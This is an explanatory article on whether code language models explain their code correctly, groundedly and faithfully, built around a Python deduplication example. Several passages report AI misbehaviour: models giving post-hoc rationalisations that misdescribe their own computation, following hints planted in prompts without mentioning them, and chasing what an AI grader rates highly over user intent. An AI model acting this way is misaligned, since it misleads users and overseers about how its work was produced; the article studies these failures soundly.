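# Grounded and correct explanations from code language models

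## What it means for a model to explain its code, and the problem posed in 2023

A code language model is a language model trained on source code as well as ordinary prose. It can write programs, repair them and describe them in words. Like any language model, it produces text in small pieces called tokens, computing at each step which tokens are likely to come next. It uses the same process to write a program and to describe one in English. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models*, trace the development of these models from CodeBERT, an early research model, to commercial services such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT.

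After only this training, a model just continues text, so it may follow a request for a function with another request. Instruction tuning trains the model further on pairs of requests and good answers so that it responds to the request. Instruction-tuned models often explain the code they write. Many also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. A coding agent is a code language model that can also read files, edit them and run commands over many steps. It usually produces a patch, which is a proposed change to existing code that typically fixes a bug, along with a description of the change in English.

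These descriptions matter more as models write more of the code. In April 2026, Google said AI generated 75% of its new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude writes 90% of its own code. Human review has become the slow step. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found across 718 firms that coding agents lengthened code reviews and raised the share of changes that needed revision.

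### One line of Python

Suppose a user asks for Python code that removes duplicates from a list `xs` and keeps the remaining items in order. The model writes `list(set(xs))`, with the explanation that the line removes duplicates and preserves order. Here `set` builds a collection without repeats, and `list` turns that collection into a list. The user tries it on [1, 2, 3, 2] and gets [1, 2, 3], so the explanation looks right.

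For [3, 1, 2, 3] the answer should be [3, 1, 2], but CPython, the standard implementation of Python, returns [1, 2, 3]. The explanation is false, and the first test happened not to reveal it. CPython stores a set in a table and places each item according to a number called its hash. Edge (2022) explains in *Python and hashing None* that numbers hash to their own values. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 therefore land in the table in ascending order, whatever order they arrived in. They can first appear in a list in six different orders, and the line reproduces only one. It does not reliably sort either. The list [1, 8] comes back as [8, 1] because a small table has eight places, numbered from zero, and 8 wraps round to the first. Edge quotes the programmer Steven D'Aprano, who calls each such regularity in sets "an accident of the implementation, not a promise made by the language".

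A different line, `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))`, does what the user wanted. It builds a dictionary, a table of keys with values attached, using the items as keys. A repeated key keeps its first position. Dictionaries have officially preserved insertion order since Python 3.7, released in June 2018, according to the Python documentation's *What's New In Python 3.7*. Both lines give the same result on [1, 2, 3, 2].

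The faulty line uses a common way to remove duplicates. Python's own FAQ suggests `list(set(mylist))` for this, as Dominik V. pointed out in a report to Python's maintainers, and it works if order doesn't matter. A tutorial page from Anthropic applies it to [1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 4, 5, 4] and prints [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], the same output that an order-preserving method would give. The accompanying text correctly warns that a set does not preserve order, but a reader who looked only at the output would conclude that it does.

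### Four properties of an explanation

An explanation is correct if its statements about the code and its behaviour are true. It is grounded if those statements rest on evidence that a reader can identify and inspect, such as documentation, a test run or a proof. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and faithful if it names the factors that caused the model to write what it wrote.

The last two terms come from research on interpreting language models in general. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They complain that many researchers conflate the two. Faithfulness also differs from correctness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that distinguishes an accurate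 description of how a model reached its decision from a sound argument for solving the task, which can exist whether or not any model used it.

The Python line `list(set(xs))` shows that each property can occur without the other three. Suppose the model wrote this line because it follows many similar requests in the training text, and the reader has seen only the run on [1, 2, 3, 2].

| Explanation | Its one property | Why it lacks the others |
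|---|---|---|
| "The items may come back in a different order." | Correct | It comes with no evidence and names no cause, and the reader has just watched the order survive. |
| "The line fails if the list has duplicates", with a link to documentation that sets hold only unique elements | Grounded | The reader can open the source, but the source does not imply a failure, and the line has just run on a list with a duplicate. It names no cause. |
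| "I wrote this because it usually follows requests like yours, so it keeps the order." | Faithful | The cause is the real one. The claim about order is false, has no evidence behind it and does not follow. |
| "A set stores items in the order in which they arrive." | Plausible | It is false and unsupported, and it played no part in the model's choice. |

Real explanations usually have some mixture of these properties. The model's original claim about order, with the run on [1, 2, 3, 2] attached, is plausible and even grounded, though false. Grounding in this sense doesn't guarantee truth, but it gives a sceptical reader evidence to examine. Here, the values in the test list first appear in ascending order, which suggests trying a list where they don't.

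A harder case is an explanation that is correct and plausible but unfaithful. Suppose the user had not cared about order, and the model had explained that it chose a set because sets are fast. That is true, and a set would have been a good choice. But if the model wrote the line only because it was familiar, the explanation is a post-hoc rationalisation, a justification made up after the answer that need not describe how the model produced the answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes human explanations similarly, as stories we produce afterwards to justify our actions plausibly.

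Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a system in which a separate component, trained on explanations written by people, produces a text about the model's decision. They argue that such a text will tend to be plausible but is not guaranteed to be faithful. An instruction-tuned model differs somewhat because one network writes both the code and the explanation. The two might draw on the same internal computation, but training on good answers does not require them to.

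How much faithfulness matters depends on what the reader does with the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing account of the model's reasoning. They regard an unfaithful account here as possibly the worst case, because the judge relies on it as a description of that reasoning. A programmer who only wants to know whether a list keeps its order doesn't rely on the explanation in this way. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that perfect faithfulness is attainable, because any readable account of a large computation leaves something out. They therefore propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks or kinds of input, instead of classifying explanations as faithful or unfaithful.

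### Three questions a developer may ask

A developer looking at `list(set(xs))` may want to know what the code does, why it is right for the task, or why the model wrote it this way. These questions call for different evidence, but a model often answers all three in one paragraph, in the same confident tone.

The program and the language determine what the code does, so the model that wrote the program has no special authority on the question. The claim that the line removes duplicates and keeps the items in order means that, for every list `xs`, the output contains each distinct item of `xs` once, in order of first appearance. A single run can refute this claim, as the run on [3, 1, 2, 3] does, but no number of successful runs can prove it for all lists. An execution trace records the lines a program ran and the values its variables took, showing how one result came about. A property-based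 test states a rule for all valid inputs and searches for an input that breaks it. Here, a search over short lists of small numbers would soon find one.

Documentation can establish what a language guarantees, which running code cannot. The Python documentation's *5.13 sets* states that sets "do not record element position or order of insertion". Behaviour that isn't guaranteed can vary. Edge notes that Python now picks a new random seed for string hashes each time it starts, unless the user fixes the seed. A test of `list(set(xs))` on a list of words can therefore pass in one run and fail in the next, with no change to the code.

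Whether the code is right for the task depends on what the user wanted, which lies outside the code. `list(set(xs))` works for counting the distinct customers in a sales record but not for listing them by first purchase. The evidence for what the user wanted includes the request, the project's documents and its maintainers' tests. The strictest form of such evidence is a formal specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do, against which a computer can check a proof. For the original request, a specification would need two conditions. The output must contain every item of `xs` exactly once, and one item must precede another in the output exactly when its first appearance in `xs` comes earlier. `list(set(xs))` meets the first condition but not the second. If the specification omitted the second condition, the proof would succeed and the user would still get the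 wrong list.

Test runs and documentation cannot show why the model wrote the line, because two models could write the same line for different reasons and it would behave identically. One kind of evidence comes from changing the request. If the model says it chose the line because the user asked to keep the order, a researcher can delete that phrase and ask again several times. If `list(set(xs))` appears just as often as before, the phrase probably had little to do with the choice. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the general form of this test, called erasure, in which a researcher removes the parts of the input that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the decision changes. Another kind of evidence comes from inspecting the computation inside the network.

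Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject users' success as evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in its input when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, though the highlights reveal nothing about how the system reached its answers. Even a chain of thought needs testing. Because it comes before the code, it can influence the code, unlike an explanation added afterwards, but the order alone does not show that it did. Jacovi and Goldberg likewise treat the faithfulness of models that supposedly explain themselves by design as a claim to verify.

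### The challenge as Maninger, Narasimhan and Mezini state it

Maninger, Narasimhan and Mezini (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy AI Software Development Assistance*, listed code explanation as an open problem. They finished revising the paper in December 2023, and it appeared the following April in the New Ideas and Emerging Results track of ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. They wanted an assistant to serve as a virtual pair programmer, working on the code alongside the developer and explaining its suggestions much as a human colleague would.

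They wrote that current code models are not designed to base their answers on concrete background knowledge, or to use it to explain those answers to the user. Instruction-tuned models often add explanations, but these result from "purely statistical computations" and "may be hallucinated", meaning invented without support. They therefore considered how to get correct and appropriate explanations of code from a language model an unsolved problem.

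The point about background knowledge is stronger than the point about statistical origin, because a statistical origin does not make an explanation false. The same computation can produce the true statement that `list(set(xs))` removes duplicates and the false statement that it preserves order. The user has no sign of which one to trust, and a link to concrete knowledge would provide it. The paper offers little evidence of how often explanations fail. It cites a study by Kabir and colleagues in which ChatGPT answered about half of a set of Stack Overflow questions incorrectly, but that figure counts wrong answers, not specifically wrong explanations. The paper also reports no experiments of its own, as its components were still concepts that had yet to be built and tested.

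The wording also leaves open whether the explanations must be faithful. It explicitly requires them to be correct, and it requires grounding by calling for background knowledge. But a model could "account for" an answer either by giving good reasons for it or by revealing what produced it. The paper's evaluation plan suggests the first meaning, since human annotators were to rank the quality of suggestions and explanations. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, such rankings cannot measure faithfulness. They can measure correctness only to the extent that annotators check the claims rather than judge how well the explanations read.

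Explanation is the fourth of five challenges in the paper. The others are these:

- Popular training sets consist of isolated functions and do not represent real software, with its many interdependent files. The proposed remedy is a curated collection of real-world code.
- Models treat code as formatted text and lose much of its meaning, including control flow (the order in which statements run) and data flow (the path that values take). The authors would give models graphs that contain this information.
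- Training rewards accuracy and neglects qualities such as security and readability. Tools that analyse code would score the model's output, and further training would use the scores.
- Even the best model offers no guarantees. Constrained decoding would set to zero the probability of any token that breaks a chosen rule.

The loss of meaning affects explanation most directly, because a model that represents a program's behavior poorly has little basis for explaining it. The last two remedies would help less with the running example. `list(set(xs))` is valid Python and contains nothing that tools for detecting insecure or untidy code should flag. The error is in the English sentence, which these tools do not check.

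In a footnote to the explanation challenge, Maninger and colleagues add the related problem of keeping a model up to date as coding practice changes. They consider this especially important for safety and security, where programmers should never use deprecated features, which a language or library has marked to be phased out. Regular retraining is expensive, so they suggest that access to up-to-date knowledge might solve both problems. The order of Python dictionaries is a mild example. The warning that `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` might scramble a list was right in 2015 but is wrong for any current version of Python, and a model that repeats it today could even cite a real page of old documentation in support.

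In a survey from the same months, Yang and colleagues reviewed 146 studies and found a similar gap. Techniques for explaining code models often disagreed. Researchers had focused more on explaining classification, such as predicting whether a piece of code has a defect, than on explaining the code that a model generates. The needs of the people who use these tools remained unmet.

There are four views on how to close the gap. The first is that a model should base its explanations on sources, using retrieval-augmented generation, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Maninger and colleagues take this view and propose a code knowledge graph that links facts about code, such as calls, data flow, documentation and forum posts. The second is that the program is a better authority than the sources, so tools should check the explanation against it by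 running tests or proving properties. The third is that models should be trained on what programs do when they run, in the hope that a model that predicts behaviour well will also describe it well. The fourth is that an explanation should recover the model's own computation, since nothing else can explain why the model wrote what it did.

Researchers disagree about how accurate explanations of code already are, and whether models that write better code also explain it better. They also disagree about whether a true explanation must also give the real reason for the code, and whether explanations help developers catch errors or mainly make them more willing to accept the code.

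## Why an instruction-tuned model can explain its code wrongly

Instruction tuning leads a model to explain its code, but it does not ensure that the explanation is true or gives the real reason for the code. The explanation can be wrong because of the order in which the model writes, what its training rewards, or facts the model lacks.

### The code comes before the explanation

Call the user's request x, the code c and the explanation e. A model that answers directly writes the code and then explains it, so the probability of the whole answer is

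P(c, e | x) = P(c | x) × P(e | x, c).

The model first samples the code c from P(c | x), the probability of the code given the request x. It then samples the explanation e from P(e | x, c), the probability of the explanation given the request and the code. The explanation only has to be a likely continuation of that request and code.

In the running example, the user asks for code that removes duplicates and keeps the order, and the visible code is `list(set(xs))`. In most of the text that models learn from, code that follows a request does what was requested. The model is therefore likely to describe the code by repeating the request, but here that description is false because sets don't preserve order. The same model might correctly say so if asked directly.

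The formula does not depend on who wrote the code. If a person typed `list(set(xs))` into the conversation as if the model had written it, the text would be the same, so every explanation would have the same probability as before, and the model would justify the person's choice exactly as often as its own.

The model can still access some information about how it wrote the code. Current language models are mostly transformers, networks that compute a series of internal states for each token and let the computation for later tokens read most of the earlier states. The states just before `set`, written h, include whatever made `set` a likely next word. The network computes h from the text, so P(e | x, c, h) equals P(e | x, c), but the model can still use the information in h when it writes an explanation. If someone inserted a line that the model would never have written, the states before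 it would make different code more likely, and the model could in principle detect the mismatch. Accurate self-report is therefore possible within limits, one of which is that later tokens never directly read the output of the last layer. However, ordinary training doesn't require the model to use these states as evidence about itself.

A chain of thought changes the order. If the model writes reasoning r before the code, the probability becomes

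P(r, c, e | x) = P(r | x) × P(c | x, r) × P(e | x, r, c).

When the reasoning r comes before the code, it can change the code. If r includes the remark that a set loses the order of the list, `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` becomes more likely. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, compared explaining first with answering first on questions about everyday situations. Models that explained first tended to be more confident in their answers, which suggests that the explanation affected the answer.

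Each factor can still go wrong. The reasoning may be false. P(c | x, r) may hardly differ from P(c | x), so the model would have written the same code without the reasoning. The final explanation may depart from the reasoning. The reasoning can also be a rationalisation itself. The forum post of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a mathematics problem in which Anthropic's Claude settles on the final number and then works out steps that lead to it. In experiments that plant a hint in the prompt, models have also followed the hint without mentioning it.

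### What example explanations teach

Instruction tuning raises the probability of each example answer, token by token, including the probability of its explanation given the prompt and code, P(e | x, c). A person or another model wrote that explanation to show why the code was right. The writer could not have described the computation of the model being tuned, because that model had not yet written anything.

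Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, examined what such examples contain. They used a version of Alpaca, a collection of machine-written requests and answers for instruction tuning, with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4. They picked 200 requests that seemed to call for an explanation, 27 of them for code, and three raters judged each answer. On average, the raters found an explanation in 64.3% of the answers and said they would have given one themselves in 62.5% of cases if a friend had asked. For code, at least two raters found an explanation in 17 of the 27 answers, but at least two would have given one in only 12 cases.

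Like explanations people give, many of the explanations were selective, giving only some of the contributing factors, and many contained illustrations, such as examples. Of the 137 explanations, the paper's text lists 61 as selective and 58 as containing illustrations, but its table lists 79 and 86, so the exact frequencies are uncertain. In the table, ten of the 16 code explanations contain an illustration.

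Both habits can help a reader. Kunz and Kuhlmann imagine someone who is asked for 12/4, answers 3, and explains it by dividing a 12-slice pizza among four people. The pizza example makes the answer clear but may have played no part in finding it. A model trained on such answers learns to give similar illustrations. For `list(set(xs))`, the run on [1, 2, 3, 2] would be a similarly handy illustration of a false claim.

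The sample contained almost no misleading explanations. Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that this is because a language model wrote the requests, which made them familiar and easy to answer. They therefore tried a less common problem, 1/7 + 1/17 + 0.54. The model answered 0.8117, but the correct sum is about 0.7417. When asked to explain, it said that the two fractions add up to 0.7117 and that adding 0.54 gives 0.8117. The fractions actually add up to about 0.2017, and 0.7117 + 0.54 is 1.2517. Despite these errors, the explanation ends at the model's earlier answer, as one would expect from P(e | x, c).

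Kunz and Kuhlmann present this as an anecdote, but they conclude more generally that the explanations are apparently not faithful and imitate human explanations from the training data. The ratings alone can't establish that, since the raters saw only text, and an imitation might match what the model did. The argument from the training data is stronger, because a model can learn to write explanations that are good by the standard of its training examples without learning to report how it produced its own answers. Developers also use Alpaca to tune other models, which then learn from GPT-4's explanations of its own answers.

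### What preference training rewards

Developers usually follow instruction tuning with preference training, which uses judgements of the model's own answers. In a common form, raters compare two answers and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score R, so that the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

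Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

Suppose hurried raters compare two explanations of `list(set(xs))`, one saying that the code keeps the order and the other that it may change it. They try the line only on [1, 2, 3, 2], where the order happens to be kept, and 70% prefer the false explanation. Its score is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the model wrote both explanations equally often before this training, the optimum gives odds of exp(0.85/β) to 1 in favour of the false one, where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, the odds are about 7 to 3, the same as among the raters. With β at 0.1, they are nearly 5,000 to 1, so the model would almost always write the false explanation over the true one, although only 70% of raters preferred it.

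Raters who also tried the input [3, 1, 2, 3] would push the model toward a correct explanation, so preference training can reward correctness to the extent that raters check it. Faithfulness is harder to reward because the reward model receives only text, and it gives the same words the same score whether or not they name the real cause of the model's output.

Some evidence suggests that this stage shapes explanations. Kunz and Kuhlmann found few subjective explanations in GPT-4's answers and think that training probably discouraged them. Using an AI system as the rater does not remove the problem either. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match the user's intent, though this is one user's impression of the model's work in general.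 When automatic tests supply the reward, they score only the code, so a correct program earns the same reward whether its description is true, false or missing.

### A test of 62 models

If instruction tuning taught models to report on themselves, instruction-tuned models should explain their answers more faithfully than models without it. Siegel and colleagues had reason to expect this, because Binder and colleagues had argued that language models can introspect, meaning that they can gain knowledge from their internal states rather than their training data. Siegel and colleagues tested 31 pairs of models from eight families, each pair made up of a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version. The models had between 500 million and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

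The questions were about ordinary language, such as whether one sentence follows from another or which of two sentences violates common sense. The pretrained models were given ten examples with human-written explanations, which they imitated. The instruction-tuned models explained their answers both with and without such examples.

For each question, Siegel and colleagues inserted an adjective before a noun or an adverb before a verb and asked the model again. An earlier test by Atanasova and colleagues measured how often the new explanation mentioned the inserted word when the insertion had changed the answer. A model can get a perfect score on that test by repeating the whole question in every explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore calculated the correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the new explanation mentioned the inserted word. This correlation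 is positive only if explanations mention the words that changed the answer more often than the words that didn't.

Suppose that for each of two models, 20 of 100 inserted words change the answer. The first model's explanations mention 15 of those 20 words and 20 of the other 80. The second model's explanations mention 15 of the 20 and 60 of the other 80. Both models score 75% on the earlier test, but the correlation is about 0.42 for the first and zero for the second, whose explanations give no information about which words mattered.

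A version for code might insert "long" before "list" in the request. If the model then switched from `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` to `list(set(xs))` but didn't mention the length in its explanation, it would have left out something that changed the code.

Siegel and colleagues tested 20,000 insertions for each of three sets of questions and found that larger models were consistently more faithful by this measure. Instruction tuning brought no clear gain. Tuned models did better on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, while pretrained models did better on whether one sentence follows from another. Much of the difference came from the length of the explanations, because longer ones mention more of the words that mattered and more of those that did not. Once the researchers accounted for this trade-off, tuned and pretrained models of the same size often performed about equally well.

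The improvement with size is encouraging, but Siegel and colleagues offer an explanation for it that doesn't involve self-report. If a problem has one natural solution, a competent model will use it and a human-sounding explanation will describe it, so the explanation will be faithful even if the model produced it without drawing on its own computation. Coding problems often lack a single natural solution, and a model may write `list(set(xs))` because the line is familiar or because it has worked out what a set does. Siegel and colleagues recommend testing on tasks that can plausibly be solved in several ways, but most of their own tasks weren't designed for this. Their measure is also crude, because it counts an inserted word as mentioned even when the explanation dismisses it as irrelevant.

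### How a model adds 36 and 59

There is more than one way to add two numbers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, added 36 and 59. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognisable concepts, and mapped how these features influenced one another and the answer.

They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other computed the last digit, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which led to a sum ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

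The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. This is the standard school method, and the arithmetic is right, but the traced computation used the other method. In the terms of the previous section, the explanation was correct and plausible but unfaithful.

The researchers also tested whether the last-digit feature had a causal role. The same feature was active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation, which in effect required adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When they replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature determined the last digit.

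This account of the mismatch between how the model adds and how it explains addition fits the training process. The model learned to add through whatever internal changes reduced its errors, but it learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe carrying the 1, and nothing made the two agree. A code model could similarly have learned `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` as a stock phrase and learned to explain it from tutorials on dictionaries.

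The researchers acknowledge that their tracing method captures only part of the computation. The example is also a single sum that the model had to answer in one word. If the model had first written out the carrying, those steps might have helped produce the answer. The example shows that a fluent explanation of a correct method can still misdescribe how the model reached its answer, but not how often this happens with code.

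### Missing facts and the habit of guessing

In the addition example the model had all the facts it needed, but often it doesn't. *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on why models generate faulty code and sorts the causes into problems with the training data, the trained model and the prompt.

Models train on public code repositories, which contain flawed programs and deprecated or incomplete documentation. Models also have little information about private libraries and have trouble following dependencies across many files. Lee and colleagues describe a test drawing on ten open-source projects in which 44% of the generated code misused at least one API, the set of functions that a library offers to other programs. A high temperature setting, which makes the choice of tokens more varied, also raises the error rate. A vague prompt leaves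 requirements open, and models often lack a way to request clarification.

Lee and colleagues focus on wrong code, but most of these causes can make an explanation wrong too. A model that has learned an outdated fact about a function can misuse the function or misdescribe it. A call to a function that does not exist stops the program with an error message, and an invented package usually fails to install, but a false sentence about a real function does not affect how the program runs.

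When a model lacks a fact, it can admit this or guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall from a firm that compares AI models. Its questions cover six fields, one of them software engineering. The firm calculates what it calls the hallucination rate as

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The rate therefore leaves out the questions that the model answers correctly and measures how often it answers the rest wrongly.

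In November 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Before OpenAI's rate rose, it had fallen sharply, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

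The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Together, these figures show the breakdown of each model's answers. Some entries in the table below are calculated from the published figures, and all are approximate.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
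| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 knows the most of these four models but also has the highest rate of guessing, so a model that knows more does not necessarily guess less. The important figure for a reader is the share of given answers that are wrong, which is about 21% for Opus 5.5 and 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon, excluding partial answers. These rates are for recall questions across all six fields combined. A model explaining code has the code in front of it, so its error rate may be quite different.

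Models guess partly because of how people grade them. Artificial Analysis (2025) pointed out that most tests reward correct answers without penalising wrong ones, which encourages models to attempt every question. The firm considers this harmful for factual knowledge but accepts that attempts which might fail are useful elsewhere, for instance in coding new features. An explanation of code falls between these cases because it accompanies code that the user can run and discard, but consists of factual claims that the user may believe without checking.

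### What is wrong with "purely statistical"

Like Maninger and colleagues, Lee and colleagues attribute false explanations to the statistical origin of a model's output. They report that code models rely on pattern matching and statistical rules, so they lack a fundamental understanding of symbolic systems. But the network that writes false explanations in this way also writes working code.

A language model is statistical in how it learns and how it chooses each token, but what the network computes in between can be quite systematic. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes Quirke and Barez's study of a one-layer model that adds five-digit numbers. The model failed in rare cases such as 77778 + 22222, where a carried 1 has to pass through four more digits. The researchers could identify the specific gap in its procedure that caused these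 errors. The Anthropic researchers found a similarly systematic computation when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the Python line `assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==` with 27. The features for 4 + 5 normally make the model more likely to write 9, but here other features indicated that a multiplication remained, and the model used the 9 as an intermediate result.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so even a good one can produce a false sentence. Constrained decoding, which Maninger and colleagues propose, can rule out tokens that break a formal rule. But "this keeps the order" and "this may change the order" are both grammatical, so a grammar rule can't guarantee that the model produces the true one.

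Instruction tuning doesn't guarantee that a model's code or its explanation is correct, but the code is easier to check. Python rejects invalid syntax, tests can expose wrong output, and developers can use both results in training. The model can write "this keeps the order" in an explanation without anything checking whether that is true.

The usual process does not require the model to support its statements with evidence. Under such a requirement, the model could write that `list(set(xs))` keeps the order only if it could also supply evidence that this is true for every list. The claim is false, so the model would have to leave the sentence out, however likely a continuation it was.

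## The case for drawing explanations from retrieved sources

Documentation, forum answers and bug reports already contain much of the evidence that an explanation needs. On the first of the four views, a model should find the relevant passages and base its explanation on them. A reader can then open a passage, judge whether it supports the explanation and cite it to a colleague. Sources are also easy to update. When a library changes, its maintainers can correct the documentation the same day, while the facts stored in a model's parameters stay the same until someone retrains the model.

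For `list(set(xs))`, such a system would search for pages about Python sets and find the statement that sets do not record insertion order. It would add this text, d, to the model's input, so that the model draws its explanation from P(e | x, c, d) instead of P(e | x, c). If the system retrieves the right page, the model should be much less likely to write "this keeps the order", though it still could.

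### Facts that a model has to look up

Larger models know more, so they might need outside sources less. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested models on 270 programming requests, most of which no code could satisfy as worded. Some broke a mathematical law, for example by asking for an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others named a package, compiler option or algorithm that does not exist. Another 91 requests were close copies that code could satisfy, included to catch models that refuse everything.

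The 17 models had between 6.7 billion and 671 billion parameters and gave 6,137 responses in total. All were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. On the 270 requests, 54% of responses contained invented things or impossible claims, which Dasu and colleagues call hallucinations. These include responses in which the model expressed doubts but wrote the code anyway. In 31% of cases the model refused or pointed out the problem, and in the other 15% it gave a sound answer in another way, such as by correcting a misspelled package name. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 satisfiable requests, so they were not cautious in general.

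Size helped much more with one kind of request than with the other. The last column of this table shows the hardest cases, which are invented packages for JavaScript (npm) and Rust.

| Model size | Hallucination rate: theoretical impossibilities | Plausible things that do not exist | Invented npm and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion parameters | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
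| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

A model can learn from textbooks that exact counting needs memory that grows with the number of distinct items, and apply this to a request it has never seen. But it can't infer from general principles that npm has no package called `dotenv-vault-lite`, because the name looks just like those of real packages, so someone has to check the registry. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave an install command, a list of options and a security tip for this package. It did much the same for all 22 invented npm and Rust packages. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which differ mainly in size, hallucinated on 79% of requests for plausible nonexistent things at 20 billion parameters and on 80% at 120 billion.

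The evidence on model size has some weaknesses. The smaller models ran at reduced numerical precision, which might have made them worse. Larger models seem to do slightly better when asked about nonexistent things, though the trend falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). One large model, MiniMax-M3, had an error rate of 31% on these requests, partly because it sometimes reasoned for so long that it never answered. The study includes no closed commercial models, so it doesn't show how often the best current systems make this mistake. A language model judged the responses, but its verdicts matched human labels on 94% of a sample of 138.

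A registry lookup would catch only some of these failures. In 47% of the hallucinations, the code tried to install, import or call something that does not exist. In another 43%, the code would compile and run, and only a comment, a name or the explanation was false. The claim that `list(set(xs))` keeps the order is one example, and checking package names would not reveal it. A lookup can also miss a wrong recommendation if the package name exists. One model recommended `pywfm` for reading oscilloscope files, but the `pywfm` in the Python registry is an unrelated machine-learning tool from 2015.

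### The proposed code knowledge graph

Maninger and colleagues wanted a source that covers more than names, so they planned to start from GraphGen4Code, a code knowledge graph from IBM. The graph consists of triplets, each containing two entities and the relationship between them. Every statement in a program is an entity (node), and the relationships (edges) show control flow and data flow.

Suppose a programmer writes the running example in two lines, `unique = set(xs)` and `result = list(unique)`. The graph would have a node for each line. One edge would show that the second line runs after the first, and another that the value of `unique` passes from the first line to the second. A system could follow the second edge backwards from `result` and find that the list came from a set, even if there were fifty other lines between the two.

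GraphGen4Code also links code to discussions on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It makes these links by matching names, a method Maninger and colleagues consider superficial. A match on the name `set` could lead to a discussion of almost anything that involves sets.

They therefore proposed two additions. The first is to record which task a forum post or code description is about, using a classifier that identifies what the writer is trying to do. In the running example, a system searching by name could find the Python FAQ entry that suggests `list(set(mylist))` and present it as support for the faulty line. If the graph distinguished "remove duplicates" from "remove duplicates and keep the order", the system could detect that the FAQ entry answers a different question.

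The second addition would link code to GitHub issues, where developers report bugs and discuss changes. The graph would also store whether a pull request (a change submitted for review) fixed the issue, because a bug report with a successful fix is better evidence than an unresolved complaint.

Maninger and colleagues describe two ways the assistant could use the graph, without choosing between them. In the first, the model queries the graph while generating an answer, as models already call other tools. In the second, the model writes the code, and a separate retriever searches the graph for similar code. The model then makes a second pass over its code, using what the retriever found to "decorate" it with explanations.

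### Explanations added afterwards

The second design has a limit that better sources cannot remove. The model writes the code before anyone retrieves a document, so the probability of the whole answer is

P(c | x) × P(e | x, c, d).

The document d affects only the explanation e. It cannot be the reason for the code c, because the system wrote c before it began the search. The system might write `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))`, find the page stating that dictionaries are guaranteed to keep insertion order, and explain that it chose this line because of the guarantee. The guarantee is real and the link works, so the explanation would be correct and grounded, but it would not be faithful, because the stated reason is a post-hoc rationalisation.

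The second design can still serve a developer who only wants to know what the code does. Words such as "I chose this because" are a problem, since they present the sources as reasons for the code. A system with this design could avoid them and describe its sources as evidence about the code.

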